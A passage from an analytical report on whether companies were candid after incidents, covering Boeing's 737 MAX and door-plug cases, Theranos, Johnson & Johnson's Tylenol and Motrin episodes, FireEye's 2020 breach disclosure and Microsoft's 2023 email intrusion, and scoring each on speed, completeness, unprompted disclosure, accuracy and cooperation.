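The SEC (2022) charged Boeing and Muilenburg with misleading investors in the November 2018 statement and the April 2019 remarks. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The charge was negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead. Its findings are still the best evidence about candor in this case, because they cover what information Boeing's leaders had when they spoke to the public.

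The criminal case dealt mostly with an earlier deception. Boeing accepted a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, and the Justice Department attributed the fraud to two technical pilots. The department stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct and that other employees had told a different part of the FAA the truth about MCAS. Prosecutors tried one of the pilots, the former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's admission still stands, but no court has convicted any individual of the fraud.

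Ryan and colleagues argue that the agreed facts understate what senior people knew. They contend that the conspiracy began in May 2013, not November 2016, and that Muilenburg, the chief executive, joined it or was at least willfully ignorant of it. Their filing is an advocate's document, and the court has blacked out several of the passages on which the earlier date depends. The legible parts are strong evidence about the period after the Lion Air crash. They show Muilenburg editing the public statement and learning of the 2016 message in January 2019, when the MAX had been in service for well over a year. They are much weaker evidence about the period before certification, and nothing in them shows that he knew before January 2019 that the pilots had misled the FAA.

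The families and the prosecutors may therefore both be partly right. Senior management could have been unaware of the original deception and still have been less than candid after an airplane crashed. The prosecutors' statement about senior management concerns the original deception, so an outsider could not rely on it to judge management's candor after the crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took a broader and harsher view in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The report blamed engineers for faulty assumptions, managers for not being open about problems, and the FAA for supervising Boeing far too weakly. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific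 Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is more reason to be cautious about the report's wording than to doubt the emails and transcripts in it, many of which the SEC and the courts later relied on too.

According to the 2021 agreement, Boeing also began cooperating only after the first six months of the investigation, during which its response "frustrated" prosecutors' work. Boeing later volunteered important documents and witnesses and organized a large amount of evidence. The Justice Department gave it partial credit for cooperating and none for voluntary disclosure.

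| Part of candor | Judgment on Boeing, October 2018 to April 2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Partly met | Airlines had emergency instructions in eight days, but had to wait longer to learn of MCAS |
| Completeness | Not met | The public statement left out MCAS, the safety board's finding and the redesign |
| Unprompted disclosure | Partly met | Boeing issued its bulletin before the FAA's directive, but the 2016 message surfaced only because of a criminal investigation |
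| Accuracy | Not met | Boeing gave the FAA a misleading presentation, and Muilenburg denied any gap in certification |
| Cooperation | Partly met | Boeing frustrated the investigation for six months and then helped it |

These judgments resemble Cruise's. The important difference is that Boeing's chief executive suggested removing a mention of the fix from a draft, whereas Cruise's leaders mostly decided to leave a false statement uncorrected.

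### What Boeing promised in 2021

A compliance program is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking, and prosecutors often require one when they settle with a company. Boeing's had to prevent and detect fraud against regulators and airline customers. Directors and senior managers had to visibly support it. Boeing had to assess its risks periodically, review its policies at least once a year, train staff, protect employees who reported violations, discipline offenders of any rank, and test whether the program worked.

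The agreement also contained something close to a contractual duty of candor. Boeing had to promptly tell the Justice Department about any evidence or allegation that its staff had defrauded a government agency or an airline customer. At the end of the three years, the chief executive and the chief financial officer would have to certify that it had done so.

Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, equal to what Boeing had saved on simulator training. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million.

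The weak point was verification. The department decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor to check its program and report on it. It cited the small number of people involved and the changes Boeing had already made, including a board safety committee, a central safety organization and new leaders. Boeing would instead review and test its own program and report to prosecutors at least every three months. The reports were confidential, so airlines, passengers and investors could not see how the work was going. Cruise's later settlement also relied on company reports.

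### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off the airplane at 14,830 feet. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing before the flight, and that the plug had gradually moved upward during earlier flights. Boeing had delivered the airplane three months earlier.

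NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains what happened. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug so that a contractor could repair some rivets. Nobody created the record that Boeing's procedures required. Someone closed the plug the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to do it was at work. Without a record, no inspector knew there was anything to check. Good Morning America reported that only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had training and previous experience in removing a plug.

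The missing record also caused problems for the investigation. Seventeen months after the accident, the NTSB still did not know who had put the plug back, according to Michigan Public (2025). In March 2024, two months after the blowout, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had not given investigators the names of everyone on the door team. Boeing replied that it had supplied some names early on, and it handed over the full list after the hearing. But investigators also obtained photographs from Boeing that helped show the plug had been put back without its bolts.

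It was easier for Boeing to be candid about the door plug failure than about the Lion Air crash. Everyone on board could see the hole, the panel was found in a Portland neighborhood within two days, and investigators could examine the airplane. Boeing had little opportunity to blame anyone else. Dave Calhoun, then its chief executive, apologized to the families of the crash victims at a Senate hearing in June 2024. After the NTSB announced its findings in 2025, the company said that it regretted the accident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). These statements don't show that Boeing had become more honest, because it had much less to gain from concealment this time.

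The episode is better evidence about whether Boeing detected problems than about whether it disclosed them, because the factory had a known tendency not to record such work. The NTSB described the failures in Boeing's process for removing parts as "repetitive and systemic", and faulted the FAA for not making the company fix them. It also found that Boeing's voluntary safety management system, meant to spot hazards before they cause accidents, had been inadequate for the two years before the blowout. Boeing was under its agreement with prosecutors throughout those two years.

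### How the prosecution ended

On May 14, 2024, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a compliance program to prevent fraud. The department's timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, lists the clauses involved, which cover leadership's commitment to the program, its policies and procedures, and regular risk reviews. The department did not accuse Boeing of a new lie, and its finding did not rest on the door plug failure.

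The breach exposed Boeing to prosecution on the original charge. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but the judge rejected the deal in December. The department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in May 2025 and asked the court to drop the case, which the judge did on November 6. He disagreed with the outcome but felt obliged to grant the request, according to Wicho (2025) in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, a post on a Spanish technology blog.

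The families appealed, but a federal appeals court held in March 2026 that it had no power to review the dismissal. It also declined to consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement, because the agreement no longer bound anyone after Boeing breached it. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its ruling took effect in June. Boeing was not convicted in the case, although it had admitted a conspiracy and broken the agreement that had spared it a trial.

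### What had pointed which way

In the summer of 2018 Boeing was one of the most admired engineering companies in the world, and the MAX was the best-selling jet in its history. That reputation was for building airplanes, so it was a weak reason to believe the company's November statement. It may have made candor harder, because Boeing had so many orders and so much market value to protect. About a day after the FAA issued its directive, Muilenburg warned his chief financial officer that the flight manual must not become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries".

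Boeing also had a public legal record, with a 1989 criminal conviction over confidential military planning documents, a 2006 settlement over procurement fraud and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. This record correctly suggested that Boeing might be dishonest after a crash, but it was weak evidence. A company with well over 100,000 employees will probably collect a few such cases in thirty years whether or not its leaders tell the truth after a crash.

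Through delegated certification, the FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve some of the company's work on the agency's behalf. This looked like a sign of trust. In November 2016, the month of the chief pilot's message, Boeing surveyed the employees involved in this work. Among respondents who acted for the FAA, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure. Muilenburg later stressed to Congress that 97 percent understood how to report it. The House committee got the survey from a whistleblower, so an outsider in 2018 could not have used it.

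The pilots deceived the FAA's training group directly, not through this delegation. The group depended on them to volunteer relevant information, so here too the overseer relied on the company for its facts. Cruise had faced several agencies that shared information with each other, and the dragging came out within days. At the FAA, one group knew that MCAS worked at low speed while another approved training on the assumption that it did not. An outsider judging a regulator's oversight should ask what the regulator can find out without the company's help, and whether that information reaches the people who need it.

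Employees who spoke up had limited effect. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, warned in the summer of 2018 that the pace of production was endangering safety. After retiring, he wrote to every member of the board on February 19, 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, and received no reply. Pierson knew of no production fault that had contributed to either crash, so a reply might not have prevented the second one. But his experience is evidence of how Boeing's leaders treated bad news, and again outsiders learned of it only afterward.

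Although breaking the 2021 promise could mean a criminal trial, the promise was weak evidence that Boeing intended to reform. Boeing signed it to avoid that trial, and a company with no intention of reforming would have had just as much reason to sign. Courts also had little power over the agreement. An appeals court confirmed in December 2023 that judges could not rewrite it, and prosecutors alone decided whether Boeing had kept it. An observer in 2022 who saw the signature, the new safety committee and the new chief executive could not have told whether the program worked. An independent monitor who published findings could have supplied that evidence, but the Justice Department had decided against appointing one, partly because of the same reforms.

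## Theranos after its blood tests were questioned

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, never had the product it claimed to have, unlike Boeing and Cruise, whose products worked most of the time and whose leaders had to decide what to disclose when something went wrong. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and ran it with its president, Ramesh Balwani. They told investors that a device about the size of a desktop computer could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Theranos used its own device for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it sold. It ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines that it had modified, and did the rest on standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

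Theranos is a poor case for studying candor after an incident. It was deceiving investors before any wrong result became public, so its later conduct can't show how an honest company behaves under pressure. The case does test the more basic question of whether outsiders could tell a fraud from a sound company by the signs they relied on.

### What outsiders could see in 2014 and 2015

The company's directors included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, and General James Mattis. Their reputations gave the young company "credibility, connections and heft", according to a press report quoted in KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company*. Holmes appeared on the cover of Fortune in June 2014, as the magazine later recounted in *Elizabeth Holmes’s Fortune cover star moment* (Sen, 2026). Private investors valued Theranos at $9 billion, according to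 Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018).

Walgreens, a national pharmacy chain, had offered Theranos's tests in some of its stores since September 2013. In July 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one of them, a test for a herpes virus. Holmes publicly supported FDA regulation of tests that laboratories develop for their own use, most of which the agency had chosen not to review.

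The main sign against Theranos was that it had not published peer-reviewed results showing that its device was accurate. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine, pointed out in the medical journal JAMA in February 2015 that news about the company had appeared in the general press but not in the scientific literature. Theranos also kept secret how the device worked, though this alone was weak evidence because start-ups often have good commercial reasons for secrecy. But a laboratory can publish how closely its results match those of a standard machine without revealing how its own machine works, and Theranos was already selling test results to patients.

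### How Theranos treated its internal critics

Erika Cheung worked in Theranos's laboratory from October 2013 until about April 2014. Her work included quality control, which meant running a sample of known concentration to check that the device gave roughly the right answer. She testified that about one in four of these checks failed, according to appeals court judge Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). Cheung raised her concerns with managers and refused to run a patient's hepatitis C sample on the device. She left after Balwani challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*.

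Under cross-examination, Cheung agreed that staff did not release patients' results while a quality-control failure remained unresolved. But Theranos's own review in 2016 found multiple cases in 2014 and 2015 in which the company had reported results after the device failed quality control, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023).

Tyler Shultz, a laboratory employee and George Shultz's grandson, took similar concerns directly to Holmes in early 2014. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, also took such concerns to her, and he resigned that November because he felt pressured to vouch for results he didn't trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours over the year.

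In the spring of 2015, Holmes and Balwani learned that John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, was investigating the company. By May, Balwani had identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his likely sources. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits, and she also tried to stop the article. At her trial, she admitted that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it. Around the time of the threats, Balwani privately suggested to her that they consider disclosing how much conventional testing Theranos did, because the news would "shock people".

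Holmes and Balwani had known about the problems for more than a year by then. As at Cruise, the leaders withheld facts that staff had given them. The outcome changed because former employees took their concerns outside the company. Cheung reported hers to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. Holmes conceded at trial that the agency's findings had vindicated Cheung and Shultz.

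Investors and patients could not see any of this treatment in 2014, but an investor could have asked who directed the laboratory and why the previous director had left.

### From denial to voided results

On October 15, 2015, the Wall Street Journal published Carreyrou's article, which revealed that Theranos did most of its testing on other companies' machines. Holmes responded on live television that the company's own device could run every test the laboratory offered. In fact, the laboratory had stopped using the device entirely by July, the month of the FDA clearance. Balwani texted Holmes that he was worried about her public claim.

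Walgreens complained that it was learning about the problems from the press. Prosecutors say that Holmes suggested deceiving Walgreens further. Balwani answered, "Bad idea. At this point they know." He then wrote that Theranos needed to be transparent, but he recommended this only because it could no longer hide the problems from Walgreens.

CMS inspectors had arrived unannounced in September and completed their survey in December. On January 25, 2016, the agency told Theranos that failings in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories the agency surveyed had deficiencies in that category, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. BioPharma Dive reported that Walgreens stopped sending samples to the laboratory.

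At first the public could learn how serious the problems were but not what they were. CMS released its cover letter, but when KQED asked for the detailed findings, the agency said it could not release them until it had approved the company's plan of correction.

Theranos submitted its response to the inspectors on February 12. The agency rejected it. 

CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter dated March 18, found fault with almost every answer Theranos gave. Theranos repeatedly wrote "No patient impact is expected" without explaining how it knew. One of its logs recorded a quality check on a batch of material four days before the batch arrived. On September 25, 2015, the company acted on a problem with a clotting test, but it did not begin issuing corrected reports to patients until November 10 and gave no reason for the delay. For several other tests, it listed the affected samples but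 supplied no evidence that it had sent anyone a correction.

The inspectors' letter assessed how Theranos ran its laboratory, on both conventional machines and its own, rather than whether its device worked. Kingshuk Das, a new laboratory director whom Holmes had hired, reviewed the data and concluded that every result from the device might have been wrong. He told Holmes that the machines had apparently not worked properly from the beginning. She blamed poor laboratory practice instead, and fought to have the company give that explanation in its report to the regulator.

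In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results that its device had produced in 2014 and 2015. Das testified that federal rules required this. Holmes's lawyers argued that the company had acted out of "an abundance of caution", but Nguyen upheld the trial judge's view that the decision was not voluntary. The correction is therefore weaker evidence of frankness than it first appears. In April Holmes was still playing down the regulator's concerns to an investor.

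Theranos therefore met none of the five parts of candor. Its corrections came about two years after Cheung and Shultz raised the alarm, and only after a newspaper and a regulator intervened. It also cooperated poorly with prosecutors. When a grand jury demanded a working copy of the database of patients' results, the government received a copy it couldn't open. Theranos shut down the original database four days later, which made the data impossible to recover. The trial judge attributed the loss to deliberate actions by people including the company's lawyers.

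The evidence that Holmes deceived investors is strong, since a jury convicted her on four counts and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, but a separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

### Endorsement and verification

Most of the favorable signs were endorsements by people who had not tested the device, and outsiders could have found this out about several of the endorsers at the time.

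| Sign | What it rested on | What an outsider could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Famous directors | Careers in government and the military | Whether any of them had expertise in blood testing |
| Admiring press | Interviews with Holmes | Whether the articles cited any independent test |
| Walgreens partnership | Demonstrations that Theranos staged | How often staff in the stores drew blood from a vein |
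| FDA clearance | The agency's review of one test | How many of the other tests had clearance |
| Support for regulation | Holmes's public statements | Very little, because the FDA's letters to Theranos were private |
| Lack of peer-reviewed results | The company's decision not to publish | The medical literature |

A company with a bad device could recruit famous directors as easily as a company with a good one, because the directors could not tell the difference, so their presence on the board was not a reliable sign of trustworthiness. But one director, James Mattis, could have checked one of Holmes's claims. She told investors that the military was using the device on the battlefield, and Mattis had overseen American operations in the Middle East until March 2013. He testified at her trial that the military had never used it that way. An investor who asked him about it in 2014, instead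 of relying on his reputation, might have uncovered the lie.

Theranos's support for regulation was weak evidence of honesty, even though a company whose tests don't work should dread a regulator's review. The FDA had been telling Holmes since late 2013 that the device and its tests needed clearance, and she had agreed to submit them. According to the SEC, she went on telling investors that Theranos was seeking approval voluntarily because it was the "gold standard". A company risks little by calling for a rule that the regulator already intends to apply. The number of tests the FDA had cleared was better evidence, and the agency had cleared only one by the summer of 2015.

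Experts at the drug company Pfizer had studied a report from Theranos years earlier, found it "not believable" and told Holmes that Pfizer had no foreseeable use for the device. Pfizer did not publish this judgment. In 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens a favorable report that Theranos had written, with Pfizer's logo on it, and she admitted at trial that she had added the logo herself. She was still sending such reports to investors in 2014. Daniel Mosley, one of those investors, regarded the supposed Pfizer study as the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable, though he could have asked Pfizer whether it had written the report.

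Expertise was not enough to judge Theranos's device when the company controlled what the experts saw. Holmes cited an evaluation by Johns Hopkins University, but the university had relied on information from Theranos and never validated the device. When Walgreens executives gave blood at a demonstration in August 2013, Theranos secretly tested it on another company's machine. Theranos could mislead regulators in the same way. Laboratories have to prove their accuracy by testing standard samples, and Cheung testified that Theranos gave regulators results from conventional machines instead of its own device.

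A reliable check would have required independent experts to choose the samples, watch the device run them, compare the results with a standard laboratory's and be free to publish what they found. Few investors could have insisted on that, but anyone could do a cruder check by getting a Theranos test at Walgreens and seeing whether the blood was drawn from a vein. Theranos had promised Walgreens that this would happen in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but the figure never fell below 40 percent. The managing partner of PFM, an investment fund that Holmes defrauded, had blood drawn from a vein when he went for a test. Holmes and Balwani assured him that Theranos had still used its own device, and he believed them.

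## Early disclosure by the makers of Tylenol and by FireEye, with two contrasting cases

Cruise, Boeing and Theranos all withheld important facts, so a fair comparison also needs companies that disclosed problems early. Johnson & Johnson won lasting praise for its response to poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, and the security firm FireEye announced in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its network. By contrast, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol secretly bought a faulty painkiller back from stores in 2009. Microsoft, which like FireEye served government agencies, took six months to correct a wrong explanation of a 2023 break-in.

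### Tylenol in 1982

In the fall of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson heard about the deaths around ten on the morning of Thursday, September 30, when a Chicago Sun-Times reporter called for comment, according to Moore's *The fight to save Tylenol* (Fortune, 1982). By then the county medical examiner's office had confirmed the cyanide and was preparing to warn the public, according to Windy City Word. The company therefore gets no credit for revealing the poisonings, because it had not known about them and could not have hidden them.

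Johnson & Johnson's past dealings with the press gave little reason to expect openness. Reporters knew the company as courteous but reluctant to discuss sales figures, and it still resented a press report from nine years earlier about asbestos in its baby powder. Yet it gave journalists access that day, partly because they had better information than it did. James Burke, the chairman, put a senior executive, David Collins, in charge and sent him by helicopter to McNeil, the subsidiary that made Tylenol.

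The best evidence of the company's candor is a small correction it made about cyanide. At McNeil, Collins first asked whether anyone used cyanide on the premises, and managers told him no. Later that day he learned that a quality-control laboratory next to the factory used it to test raw materials. The company told reporters so the next morning, reversing its earlier denial. The admission was awkward because it meant the poison could have come from McNeil.

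The admission was easier to make, though, because by then McNeil's executives had good reason to expect that the full truth would clear them. At about three o'clock that morning, Collins had learned that one victim's capsules came from McNeil's other factory, in Texas. It would have been almost impossible to poison capsules at both factories, so the killer must have tampered with the bottles in Chicago. Collins told Fortune that he didn't grasp this at first, but McNeil's executives had felt sure since the previous evening that their plant was not to blame.

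The nationwide recall came later than many retellings suggest. PR Watch's *Crisis Management "Gold Standard" Actually Tinny* points out that the company at first recalled only two batches. It also faults Burke for not calling a staff meeting until the following Monday, which seems to conflict with Moore's account of what he did on the first morning. Burke went to Washington that Monday and, by his account, the FBI and the FDA both advised against a wider recall. The FBI thought it would encourage the poisoner, and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind on Tuesday, October 5, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. The company then recalled all Tylenol capsules, about 31 million bottles, and estimated the cost at $100 million.

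The recall made the company's reputation, but it is better evidence of generosity than of honesty. Almost everyone already knew about the poisonings, so the public learned little from the recall.

Admirers often credit the company's behavior to its Credo, a written statement of values that puts the people who use its products first. Elijah Cummings, a congressman, drew the same connection at a 2010 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Johnson & Johnson's Recall of Children's Tylenol and Other Children's Medicines* (2011). Moore interviewed Burke and several colleagues about their decisions but never mentioned the Credo. Burke pointed to the company's size, saying the decisions would have been much tougher for Tylenol as a separate business. He also said he had struggled to convince McNeil's people that cost didn't matter. The Credo may still have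 influenced him, since people can act on a principle without citing it, but the evidence for this from 1982 is weaker than the Credo's fame suggests.

### Motrin in 2009

By 2008, Johnson & Johnson had the Credo and one of the best-known records of openness in American business. That November, McNeil told the FDA that two batches of Motrin caplets, sold in small vials at gas stations and convenience stores, were not dissolving properly. The company thought the caplets posed no danger, but customers might get less pain relief than they had paid for. Though less serious than the Tylenol poisonings, the incident tested whether the company would tell customers about a fault they couldn't see.

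On March 23, 2009, McNeil told the FDA that a contractor would check whether stores still had any of the caplets, and that McNeil would recommend a recall if they did, according to *Testimony of Mr. William C. Weldon* (2010), by Johnson & Johnson's chief executive at the time. Nine days later, McNeil instructed the contractor to buy all the stock and tell store staff nothing about it. Buyers were to "act" like regular customers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Sues Johnson & Johnson Over “Phantom Recall” of Defective Motrin* (2011). If a clerk asked, they were to say that their employer was checking the product's distribution. The contractor found some of the caplets in a sample of 250 stores. McNeil did not recommend a recall, but told the FDA on April 21 that it would remove any caplets left in the other stores by July 15.

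Internal emails obtained by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform show that McNeil wanted to avoid publicity. One executive described the arrangement as "a major win for us, as it limits the press". Another email noted that consumers wouldn't know about the recall, and said the "candid response" to their questions was that the company no longer made the eight-caplet vial. That was true, but it concealed why the vials had disappeared from the shelves.

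The secrecy broke down in July 2009, when an uneasy buyer in Oregon told the state's pharmacy board, which told the FDA. The agency then asked McNeil for a formal recall. *Statement of Joshua M. Sharfstein, M.D.* (2010), by the FDA's deputy head, dates that recall to early August 2009. But Courthouse News reported that Johnson & Johnson did not publicly disclose the defect until February 17, 2010, almost 15 months after McNeil's first report to the FDA. McNeil had expected the buyback to cost about $400,000. Johnson & Johnson eventually paid Oregon more than $400,000 to settle a lawsuit, according to Fox Business' *Johnson & Johnson settles Oregon suit over Motrin buyback*.

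Weldon conceded that McNeil should have acted differently, but maintained that it had meant well and had kept the FDA informed. He was partly right about the FDA. Emails in *New Documents Prove FDA Knew and Misled Congress* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2010), which the committee's senior Republican released, show that an FDA district director received the March and April reports. Sharfstein accepted that the agency should have acted sooner, but testified that the April report did not fully disclose the likely scale of the purchases or how McNeil planned to make them. The FDA knew about the defect and the removal, but apparently not about the pretense.

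People who had already bought the caplets knew none of this. McNeil estimated that only about 1 percent of the two batches was still in stores in April, so customers had presumably taken most of the rest home, where the secret shoppers could not retrieve it.

### What changed between 1982 and 2009

The Credo was in force both times, so it can't explain the difference. The company's record can't explain it either, since that record was much better in 2009 than in 1982. A likelier explanation is that a murderer had poisoned the Tylenol, whereas McNeil was to blame for the fault in the Motrin.

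The Tylenol deaths in 1982 were also more visible than the manufacturing defect in 2009. Reporters, doctors and the police were all investigating the deaths, and the company would soon have looked foolish if it had stayed silent. Few people who took a slow-dissolving painkiller would have suspected a defect. The FDA was hesitant about a recall in both cases, which left the company room to choose. Burke argued for a recall in 1982, whereas McNeil's managers welcomed the chance to avoid one in 2009.

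Leadership may matter most. Burke took over the Tylenol response from McNeil within days. When another person died of poisoned Tylenol in 1986, he was still chairman and held a press conference within 24 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*. In 2009 McNeil ran the buyback itself. Colleen Goggins, who headed Johnson & Johnson's consumer business, testified that she had not known about it, though one congressman told her he didn't believe her. If she was telling the truth, the decision never reached the people with the most reason to protect the parent company's name. But both of Burke's successes also involved an outside poisoner, so these cases can't separate the effect of good leadership from the effect of having someone outside the company to blame.

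The Credo did not guarantee candor. Studies of ethical language in company reports are a better test of whether such codes make candor more likely.

### FireEye in 2020

FireEye's business was investigating break-ins at other organizations. On December 8, 2020, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced on the company's blog that hackers had broken into FireEye and stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defenses. He wrote that the hackers had mainly wanted information about certain government customers, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020). FireEye notified the SEC the same afternoon in a filing that Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces. It used the section of the form for events that companies may choose to report. Converge Digest reported that FireEye also planned to give others more than 300 countermeasures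 against the stolen tools.

The company's investigation soon found that the hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, a supplier to thousands of organizations. FireEye made this public on December 13. The same campaign had reached US government networks, as Ashdown reported in *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service*. The disclosure helped many people besides FireEye's customers, because other victims could then look for the intruders in their own systems.

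No outsider is known to have forced FireEye's announcement, which makes it a better example of unprompted disclosure than Tylenol. But Mandia's post did not say when FireEye had detected the attack, as RFE/RL noted, so readers couldn't tell whether the company had waited days or months to disclose it.

FireEye had several reasons to disclose the theft. The thieves could use its tools against its customers, who might then trace the tools back to FireEye. Clients hired FireEye to uncover break-ins, so it would also suffer badly if someone caught it hiding one. And Mandia could describe the attack in a way that flattered the company. In the announcement, quoted by Boing Boing (2020), he blamed a nation with "top-tier offensive capabilities" and said the attack was unlike the tens of thousands his company had handled. The shares still fell by as much as 9.8 percent, according to Sebenius (2020)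 in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*.

### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and about 500 individuals. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, among others. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that the US government set up to examine major cyber incidents.

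Microsoft's servers admit a user who presents a token, a digital pass that Microsoft has signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had planned to retire in 2021, so they could forge passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open organizations' accounts too.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the break-in. On June 15 it noticed unusual activity in detailed logs, which Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra, and it alerted the company the next day. Microsoft started notifying victims within days, discovered the forged passes on June 26 and announced the break-in 25 days after the alert, on July 11. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked suspicious, and only learned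 from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account.

Microsoft's announcement in July was reasonably prompt, but it did not explain how the hackers had obtained the key. On September 6, Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations. It wrote that a system crash in April 2021 had produced a "crash dump", a snapshot of a program's memory, that mistakenly included the key. It said the snapshot had then been moved to a less protected network, where the hackers had probably reached it through an engineer's account.

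Soon afterward, Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It acknowledged this to the Board in November but did not correct the post. Early in the review it told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing about its plans to correct the post, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

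Microsoft had some reason to hesitate. It was still investigating, its count of affected customers had not changed, and it still thought operational errors had probably exposed the key. It may not have wanted to replace one uncertain theory with another. But it could have added a sentence saying it had not found the crash dump. The Board objected that customers needed to know this to judge their own risk. Customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw would worry less than those who knew it had not established how the key got out.

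The Board also thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. Microsoft had told investigators the truth roughly four months before it told its customers. McNeil had similarly told the FDA about its faulty caplets long before it told the people taking them. A regulator's praise for a company's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the company has been candid with the public.

Microsoft's published commitments gave no warning of how it would handle its error. In 2002 Bill Gates, then its chairman, told all staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, the same month it admitted the error to the Board. Both were promises to build safer products, and neither Gates's instruction nor the initiative's name included a commitment to correct what Microsoft had told customers about a break-in.

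### Comparing the delays

The time between knowing and telling varies greatly across these cases, even within one company.

| What the company knew | When it knew | When it told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson: McNeil used cyanide on its premises | September 30, 1982 | October 1, 1982 | Less than a day |
| Johnson & Johnson: Motrin caplets did not dissolve properly | November 26, 2008, at the latest | February 17, 2010 | Almost 15 months |
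| FireEye: hackers had stolen its tools | Not given in its announcement | December 8, 2020 | Unknown |
| Microsoft: hackers had broken into customers' email | June 16, 2023 | July 11, 2023 | 25 days |
| Microsoft: its explanation of the theft was wrong | November 2023 at the latest | March 12, 2024 | At least three and a half months |

On the five parts of candor, Johnson & Johnson in 1982 and FireEye come out well ahead of their counterparts.

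| Part of candor | Tylenol | Motrin | FireEye | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Met | Not met | Unclear | Partly met |
| Completeness | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Unprompted disclosure | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Accuracy | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Cooperation | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |

The favorable judgments about Tylenol and FireEye deserve less confidence than the unfavorable ones about Motrin and Microsoft, because what outsiders know about Tylenol and FireEye comes largely from the companies' own executives and announcements. In the other two cases, Congress obtained McNeil's emails about Motrin, and the Board questioned Microsoft for months. A similar search of the Tylenol and FireEye files might have turned up something less flattering.

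### Was candor simply cheap?

A skeptic could argue that Johnson & Johnson and FireEye were candid because the truth made them look like victims. According to Moore, 87 percent of Tylenol users surveyed after the deaths understood that its maker was not responsible, which supports this argument. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market still fell from 35 percent to 7 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but the poisonings caused that loss, and silence would not have prevented it. FireEye's fall in share price is a better example of the cost of disclosure, because investors had not known about the theft.

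Having an outsider to blame does not fully explain such openness, because plenty of companies that had one kept quiet. In 2009 a campaign of Chinese cyberattacks hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google was the only one that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to a source that the Cyber Safety Review Board cites. FireEye's openness therefore seems to have been unusual even among companies that spies had stolen from.

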